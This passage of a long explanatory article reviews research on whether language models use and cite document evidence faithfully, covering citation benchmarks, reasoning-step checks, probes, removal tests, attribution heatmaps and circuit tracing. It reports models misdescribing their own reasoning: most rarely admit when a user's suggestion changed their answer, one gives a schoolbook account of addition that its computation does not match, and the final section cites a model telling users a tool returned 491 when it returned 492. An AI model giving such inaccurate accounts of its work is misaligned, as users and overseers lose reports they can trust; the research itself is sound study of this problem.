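Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Across models, 34.8–51.7% of failures were good answers with a citation to the wrong page or the wrong part of the right page. Only 1.0–5.0% were good answers with a badly fitted box around the right element. Nearly all the others were wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the models cite the wrong evidence and don't just draw boxes badly.

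That is probably true of many failures, but the categories don't quite prove it. A good answer without any box counts as a wrong page. A box that misses the evidence completely counts as a wrong element, even if the model meant to mark the right one and got the coordinates wrong. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but some of its boxes contained blank paper, which can't be what it read. Image quality also matters. Halving the number of pixels per page lowered this model's joint score from 22.5 to 11.8, but its answer grade only from 72.3 to 66.8. The open models received smaller page images than the Gemini and GPT models did, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from the images.

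### A wrong citation for a table the model had read

Another question in the paper asks what a technical lead and a programmer would cost per hour in each year if a contract were extended as often as its terms allow. GPT-5.4 correctly gave the technical lead's rate as $170 in the first year, rising to $194 in the fifth. The table it cited had different prices, with $145 where the right table had $170, so the model can't have taken its figures from there. It almost certainly read the right table and then cited the wrong one.

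In the passkey case, by contrast, the model may have read from the wrong place. A stated citation isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, because the model has to write the citation too, and may get it wrong even after reading from the right place. This makes the joint score a weaker measure of how the model found the answer. It is still a good measure for a lawyer or an auditor who has to check answers against their sources, since a citation to the wrong table wastes their time wherever the figures came from.

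### Right answers after unsupported steps

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester can check the steps as well as the answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examines reasoning from ten models on four sets of questions. Two sets require the model to combine facts from Wikipedia passages, and two come from logic exams. A step counts as faithful if the passages state everything it claims or if its claims follow logically from them.

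Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning, with two people labelling each step independently. Their agreement on faithfulness was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the pieces of reasoning with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer (51.6% for the Wikipedia questions and 47.3% for the exam questions).

The share of right answers that follow an unfaithful step depends on how common such steps are, so we can't conclude from this result that it is half. Suppose 80 of 100 pieces of reasoning contain an unfaithful step, and half of those 80 end correctly. If 18 of the other 20 also end correctly, then 40 of 58 right answers, or 69%, follow an unfaithful step. If only 20 of the 100 contain one, and the proportions ending correctly are the same, the share is 10 of 82, or 12%. Pham and colleagues chose the test items because three judge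 models disagreed about them, so we can't tell from their data which case is closer to ordinary use.

A model can give a right answer despite an unsupported step for several reasons. One of the paper's error categories includes facts the model brings in from outside the passages, and these may well be true. On exam questions, a bad argument can reach the right option by luck. The step may also have had no effect on the answer. Pham and colleagues distinguish whether the documents support a step from whether the step reflects how the model reached its answer, and their labels cover only support. To find out whether a faulty step mattered, a tester would have to correct it, let the model continue from there and see whether the answer changed.

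### Telling memory from reading

If a fact in an answer isn't in the passages, it may have come from the model's training. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe, a classifier that works on a model's internal numbers, to distinguish answers that came from training from those that came from the passages.

For each of its training examples, the researchers had to know whether the model's answer came from memory or from the passage. They took a Wikipedia passage, chose a name in it and used three prompts to test whether the model could produce the name without the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the name from the passage, so the model had to rely on memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in and removed a different name, so the model had to read the passage. In both cases, the prompt ended with an unfinished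 sentence that called for the chosen name.

The main probe uses the lists of numbers that the model computes in its layers for the first token of its answer:

p(memory) = σ(w · h + b), where h = Σₗ αₗ hₗ

Here hₗ is the list from layer l, and the weights αₗ add up to one. The probe learns these weights along with w and b, and σ turns the result into a probability. On new passages, the probe achieved an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. A classifier given only the words of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording accounts for some, but not most, of the probe's success.

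The probe was also right on 96–99.6% of questions from other datasets that came without a passage, and on 92–99.6% of those with a passage that the model needed. But a classifier could do equally well by checking whether the prompt contained a passage. To rule this out, the researchers paired questions that the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages. The probe still assigned 92% of the answers to memory.

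A harder control put the right answer in an unrelated passage. In an invented example, the question asks for the capital of Norway and the passage describes a ship called *Oslo*. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724. A more complex probe, which had done slightly better on the original data, fell to 0.541, close to chance. It had apparently learned to check whether the answer appeared in the prompt. Unlike the room number in the passkey prompt, this decoy tests the probe rather than the model. Some of the probe's apparent errors may be correct, since a model might really copy "Oslo" from the passage about the ship.

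When the model could answer from memory and the passage also contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that models tend to use the passage rather than memory in such cases. We can't confirm this by removing the passage, because the model could still answer from memory.

The model made more errors when it relied on the wrong source. On questions that required its memory and came with an irrelevant passage, errors were up to 70% more common when the probe classified the model as relying on the passage. On questions that required the passage, errors were about 30% more common when the probe classified it as relying on memory. These are correlations from a classifier, so they don't show that changing the source would have corrected the answers. A tester also needs the model's weights and has to train a new probe for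 each model.

### Measuring dependence by removal

In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues instead define dependence by intervention. They give the model a question with information that points to an answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If the model doesn't give that answer, the information counts as non-influential. If it does, they remove the information and run the question four more times. The information counts as influential if the model repeats the answer at most once, and as non-influential if it repeats it three or four times. Two repeats count as neither.

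In an invented example, a user suggests that a bridge opened in 1932 and the model agrees. Asked four times without the suggestion, the model answers 1932, 1928, 1930 and 1928, so the suggestion was influential. If the model had answered 1932 all four times, the suggestion would have been non-influential, even though the original answer would still have matched it.

The researchers then compared these results with the models' own reports. Each prompt asked the model to end its answer with a line that named any information the answer depended on, or "none". A model can leave out an influential suggestion or credit one that made no difference. The main score gives equal weight to both errors:

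balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases credited + share of non-influential cases not credited)

This weighting matters because suggestions rarely change leading models' answers. On trivia questions, only 0.6–5.9% of wrong suggestions changed the answer. A model that always wrote "none" would therefore be right most of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as guessing. The table shows results for six of the study's eleven leading models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions.

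| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

When a suggestion had changed their answer, most of the models rarely reported it. GPT-5 mini usually credited the user, but it did so almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference, so its reports give little information about whether a suggestion affected the answer.

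Results for user suggestions may not apply to documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. When the influential answers came from an answer key in its system prompt (the operator's instructions), it credited 92% of them, and it never credited a key that had no influence. That result is based on 40 influential cases. The study's closest experiment to a document test used long passages that argued for a wrong answer to a science question. In that experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 0.66, and its typical error was to credit a passage that hadn't influenced its answer.

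Fine-tuning a model on its own answers, with the last line replaced by one that matches the removal test, can make these reports more accurate. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on user suggestions, and to between 0.77 and 0.84 on the science passages. When the model was instead trained to report the influence in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 there but still 0.50 in the final answer. Training only on user suggestions lowered its accuracy on search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user or no source.

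The removal test can also give wrong results. A model that gives the suggested answer 30% of the time without any suggestion has a 65% chance of giving it at most once in four runs, so luck can decide whether a suggestion counts as influential. More runs would reduce this problem but wouldn't help with redundancy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer.

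The study's distinction between agreement and dependence also applies to citations. CiteVQA tests for agreement by checking whether a cited region supports the answer. A model that could already answer the question without the document, and then found a matching passage, would pass. CiteVQA makes this less likely by excluding questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the document, but a larger model may be able to answer some of the remaining ones. Only rerunning the model without the passage and any copies of it can show whether the answer depended on that passage.

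### Failing to see the evidence and failing to use it

A model can also find the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. *MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared citations with answers in 28 models that handle images. It has 2,280 questions about documents, slides, photographs and videos, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models cite pages, images or video frames by number instead of drawing boxes, and the benchmark scores these citations using F1.

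On questions that combine several sources, Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.0 for citations and 85.9 for answers. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 33.1 and 52.6, so it often gave a good answer with poor citations. Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, scored 67.9 for citations but only 42.8 for answers, so it evidently found and cited the right sources on many questions that it failed to answer. Retrieval is therefore unlikely to be Gemma's main problem, although its answer score alone would suggest that it was.

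The researchers also used attention to divide failures into "failure to see" and "failure to use". They calculated what share of the evidence received high attention as the model wrote its response, and compared this with the quality of its citations. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the evidence high attention but cited it poorly, its answers scored only 38.89 for correctness. The researchers conclude that its main weakness was using the evidence it had seen. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B did badly even when both attention and citations were good, which the researchers attribute to poor comprehension.

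The conclusion about the larger model goes further than the evidence. That model's "failure to use" group consists of responses with poor citations, but GPT-5.4's contract answer shows that a model can use evidence and cite it wrongly. High attention also doesn't establish that the model took in the content. The 3B model's result is better evidence of a failure to use sources, because that model cited the right ones as well as attending to them.

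Another result from the same paper suggests that citations are a poor measure of which evidence a model uses. When MiMo-VL-7B-RL reasoned before answering, its answers improved and its citations covered less of the evidence on all four types of task. On questions about single documents, correctness rose from 55.3 to 61.6 and citation recall fell from 46.0 to 33.1. The model probably used evidence that it didn't cite, since using less of the evidence is unlikely to have improved its answers. The paper also states that reasoning consistently made this model's citations more precise, but its figures show that precision fell on two of the four tasks.

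*MMLongCite* found a similar split after combining many pages into one large image. On questions about long documents, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's citation score fell from 56.9 with separate pages to 20.7 with sixteen pages per image. Its correctness fell much less, from 65.0 to 54.8. The model could still read many of the pages but had trouble working out their page numbers.

### Giving the model only the pages it needs

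Ma and colleagues tested more directly whether models can use evidence. They gave four open models only the pages that contained the evidence for each CiteVQA question, then compared each model's average answer grade with its average when given the whole document.

| Model | Whole document | Only the right pages | Share of lost points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.3 | 84.6 | 26% |
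| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.3 | 79.9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.2 | 75.2 | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0 | 71.1 | 12% |

The last column shows the improvement divided by the gap between the first score and 100. Even the model that gained most recovered only about a quarter of its lost points. The researchers emphasise the gains, which suggest that finding the evidence is part of the difficulty. But for these models, most of the difficulty remained when they no longer had to find the right pages. They still had to find the right part of each page, and some points may have been impossible to earn because the reference answers aren't perfect. Human experts rated a sample of these answers 4.43 out of 5 on average.

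Finding the right document mattered more when the model was given several. When Qwen3-VL-8B received only the document with the answer instead of a group, its grade rose from 53.3 to 66.7, recovering 29% of the lost points.

This experiment ablates the irrelevant text, so it supports the causal conclusion that removing that text improved the answers. That conclusion doesn't depend on what the model cites or where its attention goes. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the irrelevant pages did harm because the model confused them with the evidence or because they made the input longer.

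### When length alone does harm

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025), Du, Tian and colleagues separated the effect of input length from that of distraction. They added irrelevant material to mathematics problems, factual questions and coding tasks, and tested five open and closed models. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the models could still retrieve all the relevant information and the inputs were well within the models' stated limits.

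Du and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. They replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, which contains almost nothing to confuse a model, and performance still fell. They moved the evidence to just before the question, so that the model didn't have to look far back for it, and saw a similar drop. Finally, performance fell even when they masked the irrelevant tokens so that the model could attend only to the relevant ones.

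The masking result is the most informative. A masked token can't take attention away from the evidence, so its content can't distract the model. But it still takes up a place in the sequence, which changes the positions of the tokens the model can attend to. The most likely explanation is therefore that models solve problems less well at positions far into a long input, even when no other content distracts them.

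"Perfect retrieval" here means only that a model can repeat the evidence when asked, which doesn't prove that it found the evidence while solving the problem. The paper's remedy is therefore to have the model recite the relevant evidence first and then solve the problem from what it has recited, which turns a long task into a short one. This improved GPT-4o's results on RULER by up to 4%. The models in the study are now old, so the size of the losses may not apply to current ones, but the controls are just as useful for testing them.

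### Distractors that take attention from the right document

Blank space is the easiest filler for a model to ignore. Real collections also contain hard distractors, which are irrelevant documents that resemble the right one, such as last year's version of the same contract. In a May 2026 study, attention on the correct document fell by 76% when 10% of the distractors were hard.

Such a large effect from so few documents is less surprising given that attention weights are scaled to add up to one, so each document's share depends on the strength of the others. Suppose a model sees 100 documents, and that before this scaling the right document has a strength of 100 and each of the other 99 has a strength of 1. The right document gets 100/199, or 50% of the attention. If ten of the distractors are replaced with hard ones that each have a strength of 64, the total rises to 829 and the right document's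 share falls to 12%, a relative drop of 76%. These strengths are invented to match the reported figure.

In this example, the right document still gets more attention than any other, since each hard distractor gets less than 8%. The model might answer as well as before, or it might mix in details from the hard distractors, which together now get 77% of the attention. We can't tell which from the attention figures alone, so a tester has to measure answers as the share of hard distractors increases. The hybrid needle test did this by adding favourite things that belonged to other people.

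### Scoring rules for a document test

Each of these studies suggests a score that a tester could report next to accuracy.

| Basis | What the tester does | Score to report |
|---|---|---|
| CiteVQA | Grades the answer and its citation separately, with a pass mark for each | Share of right answers whose citation fails |
| GRACE | Checks each reasoning step against the document, on questions chosen at random | Share of right answers that follow an unsupported step |
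| Memory-or-context probe | Classifies each answer as remembered or read, and tests the probe with decoys | Accuracy for each source, with the probe's error rate on decoys |
| Removal test | Deletes the evidence and all its copies, then reruns the question several times | Share of right answers that change without the evidence |
| MMLongCite | Records whether the model cited the right source and whether its answer was right | Share of wrong answers given with the right source |
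| Length study | Runs the evidence alone, with blank filler and in the full document | Accuracy lost to length and accuracy lost to content |
| Hard distractors | Replaces 0%, 10% and 20% of the irrelevant documents with similar ones | Accuracy at each level, and how often the answer comes from a distractor |

The removal test and the two tests that change the surrounding text need only the model's answers, so they also work on closed models, and all three can use the same questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly from the evidence alone, 84% when blank filler pads the input to the full document's length, and 70% with the full document. Length then accounts for 6 of the 20 lost points and the content of the other pages for 14. If the model still gets 25% right after the tester deletes the evidence from the full document, up to 25 of its 70 points may not depend on that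 evidence. The tester should then look for other copies of the evidence, facts the model already knew, and answers that are easy to guess.

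## Tracing failures on four standard benchmarks

Researchers built or altered most of the tests described so far to expose a particular weakness, so they knew roughly what to look for in a heatmap. A developer more often starts with a list of wrong answers from a standard benchmark and little idea of what caused them. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 such failures and tried to explain them with heatmaps. They used contrastive attribution, meaning they asked why a model had written a specific wrong token instead of a specific better one.

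The failures came from four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a ban on commas, MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains tasks that require writing short programs. In GAIA2, a model completes tasks that take many steps in a simulated environment with apps such as a calendar and a messaging service. The researchers ran small models from Qwen3, an open family made by Alibaba. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, produced the failures on the first three benchmarks, and Qwen3-4B produced those on GAIA2.

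### From a wrong answer to a pair of tokens

The researchers first asked four large language models to identify the token where each answer started to go wrong. When at least two models agreed, human annotators checked the choice. On IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, at least two models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of failures, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%. The annotators approved 86% to 97% of these looser matches. A three-token tolerance is generous for a method that explains one token at a time, because a token three places earlier has a different heatmap.

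Next, the researchers looked for an alternative among the ten tokens with the highest logits at that position, and took the highest-ranked one that corrected the answer. If none did, they tried the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model, and if those failed too, they chose a token by hand. They kept a failure only if the alternative corrected the answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Rounding in the model's arithmetic can shift the gap by about 0.5, so gaps below 1 could be accidents.

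| Benchmark | Average prompt, in tokens | Failures | Share with a usable token pair | Usable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 54 | 265 | 20.8% | 55 |
| GAIA2 | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% | 51 |
| MATH | 116 | 91 | 40.7% | 37 |
| EvalPlus | 169 | 270 | 19.6% | 53 |

The last column is the product of the two before it and totals 196, or 21% of the 926 failures. Most of the losses occurred during the search for an alternative token. Tan and colleagues found no token that corrected the answer in 67.3% of IFEval failures and 68% of GAIA2 failures. On EvalPlus, they also failed to identify a first wrong token in 43.3% of cases. These percentages probably describe a subset, since the IFEval losses at all stages would leave only 13.5% usable.

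The recovery rule keeps failures in which the model could have completed the task if one token had been different, and drops those in which it lacked the ability. The results below therefore describe slips more than missing skills. The researchers considered a looser rule and tested it on 12 failures, trying three other alternatives for each. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same, so the exact choice of alternative may matter less than the strict rule implies.

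### Attributing the difference between two logits

By the formula in the first section, logit(w) = x · U(w), the gap between a wrong token a and a better token b is

logit(a) − logit(b) = x · (U(a) − U(b))

Tan and colleagues traced this number back to the prompt with AttnLRP, the variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that did best in the masking check on LLaMA 2. The backward pass is linear in the number it starts from, so a word's contrastive score is its score for a minus its score for b. Suppose a is a comma and b is "and". If "Japan" adds 3 to both logits, its contrastive score is zero, although an ordinary heatmap for the comma would mark it as important. If "commas" subtracts 1 from the comma's logit and adds 0.5 to the logit of "and", its contrastive score is −1.5. In these heatmaps, red words favour the error and blue words favour the better token.

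The heatmaps exclude special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, which often receive very large scores whatever the prompt contains. The researchers divided every remaining score by the largest one, so a word can look paler in one model's heatmap than in another's just because some other word in the first heatmap scored higher.

### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt asks for an itinerary for a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare and adds, "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B opened with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The researchers compared the comma with "and" as the alternative. If the model had applied the ban, the word "commas" in the prompt should have had negative relevance, shown in blue, but it had none in Qwen3-0.6B's heatmap. With the same prompt and opening words, Qwen3-4B assigned the word clearly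 negative relevance. Tan and colleagues conclude that the smaller model gave too little weight to the instruction.

Their comparison of attribution methods on the same token complicates the case. Plain gradients put the strongest scores on "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If those words were important to the smaller model's choice but didn't count against the comma, they may have counted in favour of it. A small model could respond to the mention of commas and miss the "not". The researchers don't discuss this possibility, but it affects how to fix the prompt. Repeating the instruction might help if the model had overlooked it, but would probably do harm if the instruction encouraged the comma.

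When a model uses commas despite a ban, it may have ignored the ban, or the word "commas" may have made commas more likely. A tester can tell which by measuring the logit of "," minus the logit of "and" under three prompts: one with the ban, one without it, and one that requires commas instead. If the ban leaves the difference unchanged, the model ignored it. If the ban and the requirement both increase the difference, the model is responding to the word "commas" and not to the rule. The test also works on a closed model that returns probabilities for both tokens, because the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

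An EvalPlus failure shows the opposite pattern, where an unhelpful token has too much influence. The task was to return the even digits between two numbers, a and b, in ascending order, and one of the worked examples put the larger number first. Qwen3-0.6B started its loop with "range(a", which fails when a is larger than b, instead of "range(min". Its heatmap showed high relevance on an earlier "(a", while Qwen3-8B's showed much less. The researchers call that token irrelevant, but it looks more like a sensible thing to copy that happened to be wrong here, since most functions with a parameter a use it somewhere.

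### When the heatmap gives no clue

A heatmap adds up everything a token contributed by every route through the network. An attribution graph separates the contributions by layer. In the graphs that Tan and colleagues built, each node is the relevance at one position in the text after one layer, and each edge is the amount that passes between two positions in different layers. One backward pass gives all the nodes, but the edges need more work. If h(j) is the list of numbers at position j in the higher layer and g(j) is the slope of the logit gap with respect to that list, the relevance of the node is h(j) · g(j). The program holds g(j) constant and traces this product back to each position i in the lower layer:

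edge(i → j) = Σₖ hₖ(i) · ∂(h(j) · g(j))/∂hₖ(i)

This takes one backward pass for each position j. To save time, the researchers copied the input several times and traced a different position in each copy. On a text of 252 tokens, 16 copies cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. On 1,508 tokens, the time fell only from 6.23 to 3.45 seconds, and eight copies were faster than 16. The timed texts were far shorter than GAIA2's average of 12,374 tokens. Because the full graph is too dense to read, the program drops nodes with a relevance below 0.01 and keeps the strongest edges that make up 85% of the relevance between each pair of layers.

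In the main example, another IFEval prompt, the model has to suggest two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets like <<American Tonic>>, but must "First repeat the request above word for word" before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly. According to the researchers, it should then have started its answer with "<<", but it wrote "First". The logit gap of 5.25 made "First" about 190 times as probable as "<<". In the heatmap, "First" was strongly positive, and "<<" and "brackets" were clearly negative, so the model had not simply overlooked the format.

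In the graph, the relevance of the two competing words grew at a similar rate through the lower layers. At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" rose from 6.72 to 14.0, a larger increase in absolute terms than that of "First", as the words about brackets contributed to it. "First" then made large additions at the final position in layers 18, 20 and 23, and "<<" did so in layers 22 and 24, but the total from "First" was larger. The graph shows where the better token lost its lead, but it doesn't show what the model computed in layer 18, because each node is a whole list of numbers with no assigned meaning.

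The heatmap may have contained the more useful clue. The model had just repeated the request, and "First" is the word that follows the request in the prompt. This suggests that the model was copying and failed to stop. A tester can check by changing that word so that the prompt reads "Now repeat the request above". If the model then writes "Now", it is copying past the end of the request, but if it still writes "First", it probably has a habit of starting answers that way. The choice of alternative is also debatable. The request puts the keyword "brand" before each bracketed name, so "brand" was at least as plausible as "<<" as the right next token, and using it as the alternative would have produced a different graph.

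### How many failures the method explained

Tan and colleagues sorted the usable failures by whether the cause was visible in the heatmap, only in the graph, or in neither. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap was enough in most cases. On MATH, a substantial share of failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In a closer analysis of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heatmap gave no clue in 23.

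For the failures they could explain, the annotators recorded whether relevant words were underweighted (had too little relevance), irrelevant words were overweighted (had too much), or both. Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Overweighting was also frequent on EvalPlus and GAIA2, usually together with underweighting. Of 20 IFEval failures by Qwen3-0.6B, 14 showed only underweighting, one only overweighting, and five both. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the counts were 11, two and six out of 19.

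These labels call for some caution, because almost any failure could receive the most common one. The researchers selected cases in which the wrong token won, so the gap they attribute is always positive. By definition, the other words outweighed those that support the right token, and an annotator who knows the right answer can always say that the supporting words should have counted for more. A useful control would be to have annotators label heatmaps of correct answers too, without telling them which answers were correct. If relevant words also look underweighted in many of the correct cases, the pattern doesn't explain the failures. The study has no such control, although its comparisons with larger models partly make up for this.

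The two annotators also disagreed a great deal at first. They then discussed their disagreements, settled the definitions and labelled a further set.

| Stage | Benchmark | Agreement on whether the failure was explained | Agreement on the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | IFEval | 71.4% of 21 | 38.9% of 18 |
| Before discussion | MATH | 50.0% of 16 | 40.0% of 5 |
| Before discussion | EvalPlus | 47.4% of 19 | 58.3% of 12 |
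| After discussion | EvalPlus | 88.2% of 34 | 83.3% of 24 |

The pattern column covers only failures with some explanation. Judging by its sample sizes, the first round explained 18 of 21 IFEval failures but only 5 of 16 on MATH. The 19 and 34 EvalPlus cases add up to the 53 usable ones, so the second round probably used new failures, which makes the improvement more convincing. But the researchers measured it on only one benchmark. They give no agreement figures for GAIA2, where the annotators judged heatmaps of about 12,000 tokens.

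Two people who read heatmaps without shared definitions may therefore reach different conclusions about half the time. Sorting the graphs by machine did not solve this. Grouping the 23 graphs by how relevance built up over the layers produced groups of 13, 3 and 7, but grouping them by where the relevance came from produced an unrelated division. The researchers found that the largest shifts tended to occur in the last six to eight of the model's 28 layers. They suggest editing those layers to correct errors, but they didn't try it.

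### Larger models and later checkpoints

A larger model may get a question right because it handles the instruction properly or uses some new shortcut. To investigate which, Tan and colleagues took the token pairs from Qwen3-0.6B's IFEval failures and computed the same logit gaps in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In most cases the gap shrank or reversed in favour of the better token. They then divided the relevance among the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the rest of the request and the answer so far. On average, the instruction's relevance was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in both larger ones. In failures that the larger models corrected, all three parts had negative relevance. In failures they didn't correct, the division was nearly the same at every size.

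The researchers conclude that larger models improve for the right reasons. Part of the evidence for this is circular, because relevance scores roughly follow the gap they divide up, so total relevance has to fall if the gap becomes negative. The shift within the instruction is more informative, since the total could have fallen through the other two parts alone. One MATH problem also departs from a steady trend. Its total relevance, averaged over layers, was 0.693 in the 0.6B model, −1.288 in the 1.7B model, 0.168 in the 4B model and −0.036 in the 8B model.

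The selection of cases also exaggerates the improvement. The list contains only questions that Qwen3-0.6B got wrong, so almost any other model would do better on it. Running Qwen3-0.6B on the questions that Qwen3-4B got wrong would show how much of the effect comes from selection. If Qwen3-0.6B gets many of them right, much of the apparent gain is due to chance.

The same issue affects the study of training. The researchers collected IFEval failures from an early checkpoint (a saved copy) of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published intermediate versions. This checkpoint came from step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. The researchers then tracked the same token pairs through later checkpoints from that stage, one taken after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and three from a final stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

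The average logit gap fell steadily. Relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with a second drop between steps 8,000 and 10,000, mainly in the request and the answer so far. The instruction's relevance declined more gradually. The final stage changed little, perhaps because earlier training had already corrected most of these errors. Because the failures were selected at the checkpoint just before the first drop, selection itself would produce a drop there. The second drop is better evidence that training changed how the model handles such prompts.

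### Masking words until the output changes

To test the heatmaps themselves, Tan and colleagues randomly sampled 60 failures from all four benchmarks. They ranked the input tokens by attribution score, masked them from highest to lowest, and counted how many they had to mask before the error was no longer the model's most probable token.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures in which the output changed |
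|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradients | 3.7 | 96.7% |

AttnLRP needed fewer than half as many masks as plain gradients, so its top-ranked tokens had more influence on the errors. Its lead over CP-LRP is small, and the researchers say either method would work. The table has no random ranking for comparison, and masking any two words in a 54-token prompt might change the next token fairly often, so we can't tell how much of the 100% is due to the heatmaps.

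The researchers call the last column a "fix rate", but that term is too strong because the test ends when the error is no longer the most probable token, whatever replaces it. After "golden halls", the model might write a semicolon, a full stop or nonsense, and each would count as a fix. Even if it wrote "and", it could still put a comma in the next line. To measure a repair, a tester would have to let the model finish its answer and run the benchmark's own check on it.

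Masking is also the wrong fix for the most common pattern, because it can remove the influence of a word that counts for too much but can't make a neglected instruction count for more. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers use heatmaps to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite. This is reasonable, and it worked in the GPT-3.5 example with the box of pencils, but they don't measure how often a rewritten prompt leads to a correct answer.

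### Arithmetic

The heatmaps left some MATH failures unexplained. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1 (the right value is about 1.4148). The digits of the base and the exponent would be relevant to either continuation, so a heatmap that marks them shows only that the model used the right numbers, not what it did wrong with them. In another failure, the graph traced the wrong token mostly to the marker at the start of the text and hardly at all to the preceding steps of reasoning. The heatmaps leave that marker out, so they would not have shown the main source of the error.

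Tan and colleagues suggest that tracing such errors requires graphs with finer nodes. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, had already built graphs of this kind. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

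A single neuron in a language model often has many unrelated functions, which makes it hard to label. The Anthropic researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million features in place of the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number that ends in 9. The graph's nodes are these features, plus extra nodes that nobody can interpret, which stand for the difference between the replacement and the real model. The method also takes the model's attention weights as given, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one place and not another.

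To find out what the arithmetic features do, the researchers ran 10,000 sums, with every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted when each feature was active. They then traced 36 + 59 and found two paths that run side by side:

- The first path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The second path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums that end in 5, as if the model had memorised the addition table for single digits.

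Of the numbers ending in 5, the one closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schools teach. When they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, while training separately produced the features it uses to add.

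The strongest evidence for the second path comes from a different setting. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 59 plus 36 is 95, so the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This was a much stricter test than checking whether the output changed, because their hypothesis specified the new last digit.

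The two paths also suggest how to write a better arithmetic test. An error in the estimate should make the answer wrong by about ten, while an error in the digit table should make the last digit wrong. Failing to carry would also turn 95 into 85, so a tester should include sums that need no carrying, such as 34 + 51. An answer of 95 or 75 to that sum would point to a bad estimate. These predictions are based on only one traced sum, which the model got right. No one has shown that the wrong digit after 1.4 came from either kind of error.

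Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. In those cases, a trained person could often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, before running experiments to confirm it. They warn that even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does. Their success rate isn't comparable with the results on the four benchmarks, because they weren't working through a list of failures and judged for themselves what counted as insight.

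### Faults that developers have traced

By 2026, Anthropic was using these graphs to examine new models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes a fault that automated tests had found. When a tool returned a surprising result, the model sometimes told the user that the tool had returned a more expected one. In one case, the correct answer to a mathematics problem was 491 but the tool returned 492, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

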